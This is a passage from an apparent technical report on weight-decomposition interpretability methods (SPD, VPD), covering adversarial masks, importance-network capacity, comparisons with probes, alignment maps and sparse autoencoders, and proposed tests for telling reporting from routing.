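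The decomposition recovered these two steps. Five of the six attention matrices used a single subcomponent each, out of 100 available. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, used 11, with about five active at a time. When the scores served as masks, the decomposition's outputs were almost identical to the target model's, with a divergence of 0.0001.

The attention patterns matched the target model's less evenly, with a divergence of 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. Much of the mismatch is probably harmless, since the first layer's attention matters at only one position in each sequence, and the decomposition leaves the matching step inactive almost everywhere else. The losses compare only final outputs, so they do not train the decomposition to reproduce attention that does not affect the output.

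## Adversarial masks and what they reveal

Random masks can miss serious errors because they almost never remove many subcomponents at once. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are inactive on an input, with scores of 0, and each gets an independent mask between 0 and 1. The chance that all 1,000 masks fall below 0.1 in a single draw is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Nearly every draw leaves about half of the inactive weight in place.

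Now suppose that 500 of these subcomponents each add 0.01 to the output and the other 500 each subtract 0.01, so they cancel when all are on. Under random masks, the expected squared error is 1,000 × 0.01² / 12, or about 0.008. But removing only the 500 that subtract raises the output by 5, for a squared error of 25. This worst case is 3,000 times the average, and no realistic number of random draws would produce an error close to it.

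The eight-direction ring, in which the importance network picks the direction closest to the input, has a similar gap. For an input x along one of its directions, the seven inactive directions add 3x at full strength and the filler subtracts 3x. The worst masks keep one of these contributions and remove the other. The output is 4x with all the directions on and the filler off, and −2x with the seven inactive directions off and the filler on. Both are wrong by 3x, so for an input of length 1 the squared error is 9, compared with an average of 1.0 under random masks.

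| Decomposition | Expected squared error, random masks | Squared error, worst masks |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 5, with filler | 0.31 | 2.25 |
| Ring of 8, with filler | 1.0 | 9 |
| Ring of 16, with filler | 4.7 | 49 |

Splitting the filler into many small pieces lowers the average error but doesn't change the worst case, because adversarial masks can switch all the pieces on or off together.

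### How VPD searches for damaging masks

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues released in May 2026, adds a search for such masks to SPD's training. SPD draws the number r in each mask entry, m = g + (1 − g)r, at random. VPD also runs gradient ascent on r, which gives the adversarial loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;=\; \max_{r\in[0,1]}\; D\big(f(x\mid W),\; f(x\mid W'(r))\big)$$

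where W′(r) stands for the masked weight matrices and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities. After each step of the search, VPD moves any r outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.

The search uses the same error signal δ that trains the importance network. For a subcomponent with input h and write vector u, the gradient for r is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = (1-g)\,h\,(u\cdot\delta)$$

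The gradient for r is the same as the gradient for the score g, except that the factor 1 − g replaces 1 − r. In the earlier example with g = 0.3, h = 2 and u · δ = −0.1, it is 0.7 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.14. Gradient ascent therefore lowers r and removes more of the subcomponent, while gradient descent raises g and limits how much the search can remove. At g = 1 the factor 1 − g is zero, so the search has no influence on the subcomponent. The importance network can thus protect a subcomponent only by scoring it as more necessary to the output, which increases the penalty. Alternatively, training can change the subcomponents until removing this one does no harm.

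VPD also meets the faithfulness requirement differently. In each matrix, it treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as an extra part, the Δ-component, so that all the parts add up exactly to the original weights. The Δ-component always has a score of 0, so it is an explicit version of the ring's filler. Because it can have a rank above one and could hide a lot of computation, Bushnaq and colleagues apply both kinds of mask to it and add a loss that keeps it small.

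The random masks stay in training with the same weight as the adversarial ones, 0.5 each. They keep training from stalling early on and from improving the worst case while making results on ordinary ablations worse.

### Which inputs share a mask

Running a full search from scratch at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD keeps the values of r from one batch of texts to the next and updates them three times per batch. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to stop the search from tailoring its masks to single inputs, so their general rule is that it must use the same r for every input in a batch.

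Their evaluation follows this rule by starting a new search for each batch and fitting one value of r per subcomponent to all the texts together.

The training settings don't follow the rule literally. Each of the 512 token positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch has its own values of r. With 38,912 subcomponents, that is about 1.3 billion adjustable numbers. The values are instead shared over time, because they carry over from batch to batch while the texts change. At the learning rate used, an update typically changes r by about 0.01 or less, so a value needs at least 30 batches to move from 0 to 1. By then it has been used on at least 30 different texts and has had little chance to adapt to any one of them, so the settings still serve the rule's purpose.

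A search that never restarts might get stuck at a poor local maximum during training, which would make the adversarial loss misleadingly low. Evaluation therefore uses fresh searches, and the final losses show that this matters. The adversarial loss was 0.57 in training but 0.93 with a fresh search. The random-mask loss was 0.24 in both training and evaluation, so the new texts can't explain this gap. Some of it may arise because training masks only a random selection of matrices at each step.

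### The frequency penalty

VPD's other new loss addresses the problem that two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into a single rank-one matrix. The ordinary penalty doesn't favor splitting them into two subcomponents, because one or the other would still have to be active wherever the single subcomponent was. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to serve one computation when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated one when its input was strongly negative.

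The frequency penalty makes each use of a subcomponent more expensive the more often the batch uses it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{positions}} |g_c|^p$$

Here N is the number of token positions in the batch, 32,768 in the main run. If scores are all 0 or 1, s is the number of positions at which a subcomponent is active. A subcomponent active at half the positions contributes about 229,000 to the sum. Splitting it into two that are each active at a quarter of the positions lowers the combined contribution to about 213,000.

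The logarithm comes partly from an argument about precision. A rounding error in a subcomponent's weights does harm wherever the model uses that subcomponent, so a frequently used subcomponent needs more bits to keep the total harm below a given limit. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the logarithm largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

The frequency penalty also rewards the wrong kind of splitting. The ordinary penalty had a coefficient of 0.0002 and the frequency penalty 0.0001, so a subcomponent that is always active adds 0.0002 + 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0017 to the loss per position. The correct decomposition of a 2 × 2 identity matrix has two of these, for a total of 0.0034. The eight-direction ring has one active subcomponent per position, and if inputs point in all directions equally often, each is active an eighth of the time. Its total is 0.0002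 + 0.0001 × 12 = 0.0014. The ring's penalty is therefore lower by 0.0020 per position, ten times the difference under the ordinary penalty alone. This advantage is still far too small to offset the ring's error under random masks, but a false decomposition with a smaller average error could now score better than the correct one. Rewarding narrow subcomponents more strongly therefore makes VPD more dependent on its masks to reject invented ones.

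### A language model under different masks

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD has four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average score was above one in a million. An average of 205 were active at each token position, or about nine per matrix, and 92 of those were in the last layer.

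The table adds more kinds of mask to the earlier cross-entropy figures, all with the Δ-components left out. For each loss, the last column gives the share of training compute the target model had used when it reached that loss.

| Masks | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
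| Fully on if the score is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Fully on if the score is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Scores used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Fully on if the score is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column looks harsh because language models improve slowly late in training, so a rise of just 0.01 in the loss corresponds to losing nearly a fifth of the compute. Even so, the fourth row is a poor result. Its mask keeps every subcomponent with any importance at full strength and deletes the rest, and the remaining model predicts text about as well as the target model did after 12% of its training. The comparable figure was 10% when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activity of a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute.

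Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 hardly changes the result, so subcomponents with very low scores contribute little as a group. Using the scores themselves as masks does worse than either cut-off, presumably because it weakens subcomponents with middling scores that the output requires at full strength.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without the adversarial loss, kept all other settings the same, and compared the two at different values of r. The adversarial loss greatly improved the model's predictions, especially at small values of r, where the masks remove most of what the scores allow.

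Random masks rarely test this region, as the example with 1,000 subcomponents shows. If the inactive subcomponents together contribute A to the output, removing half of each gives a squared error of A²/4, and removing them completely gives A², four times as much. A decomposition trained only on random masks can therefore look acceptable and still fail when someone deletes everything it scores as unimportant.

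The control run is good evidence that random masks alone were not enough for this model, but weaker evidence that training needs an adversarial search, because a simple loss at small r might have improved the same region. A third run with that loss and no search would test this. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that searches against decompositions trained without the adversarial loss found masks with worse-than-random reconstruction.

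### The decomposition under longer attacks

VPD's decomposition withstands only short searches for adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked it with masks shared across a batch of 128 texts and measured the KL divergence from the target model's predictions.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
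| 320 | 40.2 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. If it ignored the text and gave every token the same probability, the divergence could be at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The divergences in the last two rows are far higher, so the masked model gives almost no probability to the words that the target model expects.

None of these masks can weaken a subcomponent that scores 1, and most of the damage must come from subcomponents with low scores. Taken literally, the claim that the model can lose its inactive subcomponents in any combination is therefore false for this decomposition. The random-mask results support the weaker claim that removing a subcomponent that scores 0 does little harm on average, as long as nobody chooses the combination to do damage.

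The table doesn't show which parts are responsible. Nearly 29,000 subcomponents are almost never active, but an attack can still use any weight they carry, as well as the Δ-components. The cause could be a few badly scored subcomponents, or thousands of tiny contributions that happen to add together. Better training could correct the bad scores, but the combined effect of tiny contributions might be unavoidable, and Bushnaq and colleagues rely on this possibility when they argue against demanding full robustness.

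### Why good results with the scores as masks prove little

Bushnaq and colleagues track reconstruction error with the scores used directly as masks, which seems the most natural test because it keeps exactly what the importance network scores as important. They warn against training on this measure, because they found that adding it to the training loss makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial to achieve without the decomposition capturing any more of the target model's computation. The ring shows why, since it has no error on inputs along its directions when the scores are the masks.

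The warning affects how much weight to give other results. Christensen and Smith trained their decomposition of GPT-2 small partly on this loss, so close agreement under the same masks would be weak evidence for it. VPD did not use this loss in training, so its cross-entropy of 2.99 is more informative than a better figure from a method that did.

The same problem appears when researchers look for the subcomponents behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues froze the decomposition and optimised new scores for this prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once with the scores as masks.

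| Masks used to find the subcomponents | Number kept | "her", scores as masks | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Scores only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

In an appealing interpretation of the small set, four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb. This interpretation also works for "The lady lost". But adversarial masks on the other subcomponents reduce the probability of "her" to almost zero, so the prediction depends on them too. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many of them normally suppress other continuations. Random masks did not reveal this dependence, and a set of 14 subcomponents found with random masks alone failed under adversarial masks in the same way.

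Both sets give "her" a higher probability than the target model does. This is partly because the objective rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the target model's 0.586, but an explanation that outperforms the model it explains should still raise suspicion.

On a second prompt, "< u , v", only the adversarial masks agree with a direct intervention on the target model. The target model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547, and deleting the relevant attention outputs in its second layer at the last position lowers this to 0.015. The same deletion in the set of subcomponents found with adversarial masks gives 0.021 under adversarial masks. With the scores as masks, the probability stays at about 1.000, as if those attention outputs did not matter.

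These results matter for learned masks in general, because the subcomponents were frozen and only the scores could change. However, the attack on these sets was weak. It ran for only four steps and used the same settings as the search that found the larger set. A longer attack might lower the 0.443 much further.

### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. They consider models with more circuits than neurons. Only a few circuits are in use on any one input, and each of the others adds a little interference. The model still works because the interference has random signs and mostly cancels. We would like to call the unused circuits unimportant, but an unrestricted search could change the output by deleting only those whose interference is negative.

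In the example with 1,000 subcomponents, adversarially chosen masks produce a squared error of 25 on a single input from contributions of 0.01 each, which no sensible explanation would include. Requiring full robustness would force the importance network to score all 1,000 as important.

Sharing the masks across inputs is meant to prevent this, and in the simple case it does. Suppose the signs of the interference vary independently from input to input. For any fixed mask, the average squared error over many inputs is then

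$$0.01^2\sum_{c=1}^{1000}(1-m_c)^2 \;\le\; 0.1$$

so the search can do no better than delete everything. If the signs are the same on every input, a single mask still reaches 25 on all of them. A shared mask can thus tell a systematic defect from random interference, at least when there are enough inputs.

This makes the reply hard to apply to VPD's own robustness table, because those attacks already used shared masks. The batch of 128 texts has 65,536 token positions, and the search had about 39,000 values of r to adjust. That leaves some room to fit the interference by chance, but in the simple linear case, random-matrix theory limits the gain to roughly a factor of three, which makes a divergence of 40 hard to explain. Real interference, however, is correlated between neighbouring words and may lean to one side on most inputs, and small errors can grow as they pass through four layers.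 These effects could account for part of the failure, but Bushnaq and colleagues themselves would count interference that leans the same way on most inputs as systematic.

Bushnaq and colleagues also offer a second, more practical standard, based on the ablations someone would actually perform. A researcher who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that are active on biology texts. That choice is very unlikely to match a mask found by 320 steps of gradient ascent, and the edit might still be useful even if it went wrong on a few unrelated inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that inactive circuits are somewhat involved in the output, so a description that leaves them out is mostly, but not completely, faithful.

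This is reasonable for edits that people choose by topic. It is less convincing when researchers optimise their masks, as they do in most searches for small circuits. The six subcomponents for "her" came from such a search, which found a misleading combination without anyone trying to do damage. Optimisation makes rare combinations common, so a decomposition needs to be more robust if researchers intend to prune it by gradient descent than if they only plan to edit it by hand.

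The attack may also be too strict because a mechanism of rank two needs two subcomponents, and the search can switch off one while leaving the other on, even if the model never uses them separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters. Repeating the attack with the same value of r for every member of a group of subcomponents would help to find out.

The number of attack steps is a poor measure of how much robustness is enough, because nothing connects 20 or 320 steps to a use of the decomposition. Robustness is required so that explanations of different inputs still hold when researchers combine them, so a better test would use masks that switch on the subcomponents active on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest concentrating the search on these combinations to make it more effective in training. As an evaluation, this search would ignore most of the finely tuned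 masks that nobody would use, and it would still expose the ring.

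## How large the importance network is and what it may read

The more an importance network can compute, the more false solutions the masks have to rule out. SPD's networks could compute very little. Later importance networks read whole activation vectors, then other words in the text, and finally every layer of the target model.

### From a single number to every layer

In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent a network with 16 hidden units and a single input, the dot product h = v · a. In the smallest toy model, 20 of these networks scored the subcomponents of a matrix with 10 entries, so the explainer was more than 60 times as large as the matrix it explained. This was fairly harmless, because each network could learn only which values of h make its subcomponent matter and had no access to other subcomponents, layers or words. Bushnaq and colleagues expected larger models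 to need more expressive networks, such as ones that might read the dot products of all the subcomponents.

Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" is probably more important than the first. But a network that reads one word at a time must give both the same score if the model's activity is the same at each, and in the first layer it nearly is. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small single-head attention layer in front of the scoring networks. This layer collects information from across the text and adds learned codes for each word's position.

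An accurate score can also depend on later words. For example, whether GPT-2 needs a subcomponent at "bank" may depend on whether the later word "manager" attends to "bank". Information in GPT-2 flows only forwards, so the activity at "bank" contains nothing about "manager", and an explainer that read only the words up to "bank" could lack information needed to score the subcomponent accurately.

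VPD uses one eight-layer transformer to score all 38,912 subcomponents together. At each position, it receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices and attends to both earlier and later positions in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can respond strongly to an input and still be unimportant, because later parts of the model suppress its effect. To recognise such cases, the explainer needs information about what happens in later layers.

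The same inputs also reveal the answer. Activity in the last layer almost determines the target model's prediction, and activity at the next position shows which word came next. DiffMask avoids this kind of leakage by not reading later layers, but VPD has no such restriction and relies on its masks instead.

### Counting parameters and choices

The totals below are this report's own calculations from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues published. In each of the target model's four layers, five matrices take 768 inputs each and one takes 3,072, so the importance network receives 4 × (5 × 768 + 3,072) = 27,648 numbers per position.

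| Part of the importance network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 million |
| Attention, eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134.2 million |
| Feed-forward, eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 million |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 million |
| Total | | 539.0 million |

Small additive terms bring the total to about 540 million parameters. The 24 matrices that the network helps decompose have 28 million, so the network is 19 times as large as they are and eight times as large as the whole target model, including its word representations.

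As the toy model shows, this ratio is a poor guide to risk. The more important concern is that a transformer of this size, with these inputs, could learn to predict text on its own. The network's size also affects how short the explanation is. A list of 205 active subcomponents briefly describes what happens at one position, but the rule that produces the list takes 540 million parameters, and nobody has explained it.

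The list itself can carry a lot of information. The number of ways to choose 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents corresponds to

$$\log_2\binom{9972}{205} \;\approx\; 1{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

at each position. Naming one of the model's 50,277 tokens takes log₂ 50,277 ≈ 15.6 bits, as in the earlier count for input features. Matching the target model's output requires probabilities as well as a single token, but ten candidate tokens with an eight-bit probability for each would still take only about 236 bits. Even the second layer, which has the fewest active subcomponents, allows about 128 bits with 19 active out of 848.

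These figures are upper bounds, because they treat every combination as equally likely, whereas real subcomponents often occur together. They are also not evidence of routing. A correct decomposition of the same size would have the same capacity, since a model that uses different mechanisms on different inputs produces an informative list. For routing to occur, the subcomponents would also have to turn the choice into the right output, and that output would have to stay right when the masks are applied. The calculation shows only that limited capacity would not prevent routing.

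### Whether the masks make this power harmless

There is a good argument that the size of the importance network shouldn't matter. If the output is the same under every permitted mask, the choice of scores cannot contribute anything to it. A more powerful network can then only get better at predicting which subcomponents the model can do without, and restricting it would make the scores less accurate for no benefit.

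The argument is valid, but the condition is only approximately true, because VPD's decomposition withstands only short searches for damaging masks and fails badly against long ones. A powerful network can exploit any errors the training masks miss. SPD had a second safeguard, because its tiny networks were probably too limited to run the ring of specialised subcomponents. VPD has better masks but lacks that safeguard, so it relies on the masks alone.

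Even with perfect robustness, an explainer could still use hindsight by choosing its scores to fit the answer. For example, the model that decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s might be given the list 8, 8, 8, 1. An explainer that knows the answer can score two of the 8s as important and the other two digits as unimportant. If only the model's final answer is checked, no mask can expose this, because two 8s always remain and outnumber the single 1 whether or not it is present. On a list with more 1s, the explainer would score only 1s as important. The scores correctly show which digits the model can do without, but they don't show that it compares two counts.

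VPD is less exposed to this than the example suggests, because its loss compares full probability distributions and an altered count would often change the model's confidence. Still, the example shows that although robust masks prevent the scores from computing the output, they do not guarantee that the scores list everything the model used.

### Lessons from probes and alignment maps

Researchers have debated how powerful an explainer should be since they began using *probes*, small networks trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. A probe may succeed because the activity represents the property or because the probe itself has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can learn a task by itself.

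Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word in the vocabulary the same random label wherever it appears. Because the labels are unrelated to language, a probe can learn them only by memorising. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The second task in the table is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and its control task uses random attachment rules.

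| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Measuring selectivity also changed a conclusion about where ELMo represents parts of speech. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the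 second (31.4 against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the control task as a baseline. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the ideal model for the control task simply memorises each word's label. This limits what the method could show about an importance network, where the main worry is computation rather than memorisation.

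However, a control can target other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning a state occurs, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gap was about 0.28 when the probes read LLaMA 3.1 8B and slightly smaller, about 0.26, when they read Qwen 2.5 7B.

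An importance network changes what the model computes during training, so it is closer to an *alignment map* than to a probe, which only reads the model's activity. Researchers use alignment maps to test whether a model implements a particular algorithm. The map converts a hidden state into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back and lets the model continue. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, the test succeeds. The map is trained on these swaps by gradient descent while the model stays frozen.

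Most studies allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this limit, a map that passes every swap exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. Passing the test is then uninformative. The main conditions for the proof are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that every layer can produce every output. Under these conditions, the map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable and write a state that leads to the required output.

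The experiments extended the result to networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In the task, a model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. A powerful map aligned randomly initialised language models with an algorithm for this task at 100% accuracy. It also worked on trained models too small to solve the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

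The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples, so the maps did generalise in these tasks. For one algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

Restricting maps to linear functions doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose its value is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", while a separate direction has value −1 for singular and +1 for plural and controls whether the verb is "is" or "are". A map can use a single coordinate halfway between the two directions. Replacing its value for "man" with its value for "woman" shifts both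 directions by 2, which moves the number from −1 to +1 and changes the verb to "are". Someone using the test would conclude that the model chooses verbs by gender. Sutter and colleagues report finding such features in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

An importance network has much less freedom than an alignment map. It can only scale subcomponents by factors between 0 and 1, the subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, and training tries many masks other than the scores. The alignment results therefore don't prove that VPD's network is routing, but they do show that a researcher learns little when a powerful explainer passes a test that uses the same intervention it was trained on.

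### When the explainer is too weak

An explainer that is too limited also misreports, though in a different way. Suppose SPD's small network cannot distinguish two situations, and the output needs a subcomponent in only a share q of them. With a contribution of size A and a penalty of βg², the earlier calculation for the best score becomes

$$g \;=\; \frac{qA^2}{qA^2 + 3\beta}$$

If β is 1% of A² and the subcomponent matters half the time, the score is 0.94 in both situations, so the subcomponent looks important at both instances of "bank" when it matters at only one. If it matters just 1% of the time, the score is 0.25, and the masks can remove up to three quarters of it even when it matters. Common mechanisms therefore appear more active than they are, and rare ones appear easier to remove than they are.

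Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that even VPD's network is too simple to score every subcomponent at every position. They suggest that better architectures would give more accurate scores, but a more powerful network is also a reason for more caution.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Their *encoder* identifies the features present in a model's activity, and their *dictionary* of directions rebuilds the activity from those features. The two train together, so the encoder is also a jointly trained explainer. It is usually a single linear map followed by a simple cut-off. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the *amortisation gap*, the loss in quality from using such an encoder instead of searching for the best sparse code for each input.

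A small example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and there are three features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Only one is present at a time, at any positive strength a. The encoder reports the third feature when a weighted sum of the two numbers exceeds a threshold. To avoid falsely reporting it on (a, 0) and (0, a) for every a, the encoder needs a threshold of at least zero and no positive weights. The sum then can't exceed the threshold on (a, a) either, so the encoder always misses the third feature. A method that picks the direction that best matches the activity identifies all three features correctly.

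*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves the general result that no encoder of this kind can recover every sparse code when there are more features than numbers in the activity. Methods with several steps can come close. The proof concerns the worst case, and earlier work found that simple encoders can recover most codes under suitable assumptions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that more expressive encoders recover codes better and give more interpretable features. Because the dictionary trains with the encoder, a weak encoder can also distort the dictionary by favouring directions it can detect.

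*Feature absorption* comes from the sparsity penalty, so a more powerful encoder does not prevent it. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "short". The word "short" has both properties, so a correct code needs two active features. But if the dictionary's "short" feature also includes the "starts with S" direction, one active feature is enough. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, but the "starts with S" feature is now inactive for a word that starts with S. A perfect encoder would produce the same code, because it is the best code for that dictionary.

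SPD's random masks discourage absorption. The general subcomponent would remain with a score of 0, along with a filler that cancels the duplicate. If the duplicated contribution has length 1, the independent masks on the general subcomponent and the filler cause an average squared error of 1/12 + 1/12, or about 0.17, which is far more than the penalty saved at ordinary settings.

The method in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) gives up this protection. Its importance network is a sparse autoencoder's encoder, which reads one token at a time and switches each weight component fully on or off. The encoder and components train together to reproduce the output of a single weight matrix. The method leaves out VPD's faithfulness and ablation losses because they had mixed or negative effects in the paper's tests. For GPT-2 small, the encoder has about 19 million weights,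 while the matrix it helps decompose has 2.4 million. The encoder is far simpler than VPD's network, but nothing in its training penalises a ring.

The reported results are nevertheless much better than VPD's on larger models. A language model was shown five text examples and had to pick the one on which a component was inactive (chance is 20%, according to Cao and colleagues). On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for the new method's components and 20% for VPD's. On Qwen-3-8B, the rates were 57% and 22%. The comparison covers one matrix per model and depends on how well VPD was tuned, because VPD is sensitive to its penalty. The test also cannot detect routing, since each subcomponent in a ring would respond to a coherent set of inputs and could pass easily.

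Deleting components from the weights is a more relevant test because the edited model runs without the encoder. With the new method, edits aimed at a single feature in Qwen-3-8B were 6.7 times as well targeted as random edits, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But subtracting a component changes the output along its write direction whenever its read direction is present in the input, even if the original matrix never contained that component. Christensen and Smith's edits to GPT-2 avoid this problem by removing only as much of each direction pair as the original matrix contains.

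## Tests that tell reporting from routing

A decomposition can score well under the masks used in training even if its importance network does part of the computation. A better test changes something that was fixed during training. EVAL-X does this for feature selectors by grading their choices with a model that wasn't trained on those choices. There are several ways to do this for weight decompositions.

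| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Sign of routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capacity | target model, data, losses | number of subcomponents available | the number in use keeps growing |
| Repeated seeds | everything except starting values | starting values | each run finds different parts |
| New scores | target model, subcomponents | importance scores | very different scores give an equally good or better output |
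| Internal agreement | the finished decomposition | where in the model to compare | outputs match but hidden activity does not |
| Weight editing | all other weights, with no importance network | one subcomponent | the edit fails or spills onto unrelated text |
| Untrained model | method and settings | the target model's weights | results look as good as on a trained model |

### Extra capacity

A lookup table improves with every entry, so a decomposition that works like one should use as many subcomponents as it is given. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their language model with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main decomposition. Each run had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, those active at least once per million tokens. (The earlier figure of 9,972 uses a looser definition, an average score above one in a million.) Sparsity and reconstruction stayed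 about the same. Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

A larger transcoder might simply find more real features. To check, the researchers compared the directions features write to and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the features in a small single-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the large one, which suggests the large one had split them. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run.

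The flat count is the stronger of these two results. Few double matches could also mean few matches of any kind, and VPD's write directions differ a lot between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the pattern holds for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which partly addresses this concern.

A flat count rules out a lookup table that grows with capacity, but a small ring of specialised directions could still exist. Under random masks, each direction added to a ring increases its error, however finely the filler is divided, so a ring would stop growing at a size that depends on the penalty rather than on the number of spare subcomponents. The sweep covers one language model, though Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed, including toy models and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

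### Repeated seeds

If the target model has one correct set of parts, a good method should find it from any starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five VPD decompositions that differed only in their random seed. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another, then averaged these similarities.

| What the runs were compared on | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
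| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD subcomponents (read and write together) | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |

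The similarity of 0.28 is far above the starting value, so the runs share structure. But it is too low for a researcher who names a subcomponent in one run to expect to find it again in another. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32.

Bushnaq and colleagues regard consistency across seeds as desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness, and they are unsure how much it matters. Neural networks may allow many equally faithful decompositions, in which case different seeds would produce different ones without any being wrong.

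The identity matrix example supports their caution. If two runs both produce a ring of eight directions, each rotated at random, every direction in one ring is within 11.25° of a direction in the other, and the average best similarity is 0.99. If both runs instead find a correct decomposition, the average is only 0.90, because any two perpendicular directions are correct when inputs point every way, and the two pairs can differ by as much as 45°. The routed solution therefore looks more consistent than the correct one. The same problem may affect the table, where the most consistent method, the single-layer transcoder, is also the one that split more than half its features.

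Comparing runs with different seeds is more useful for checking a specific claim. If five runs all contain a subcomponent that responds to German text, and removing it has the same effect each time, low average similarity between the runs does not weaken a claim about that subcomponent.

### New scores for the same parts

Joint training changes the parts and the scores together, so an obvious test is to freeze the parts and find the scores again. Bushnaq and colleagues do a version of this when they look for the subcomponents behind a single prediction:

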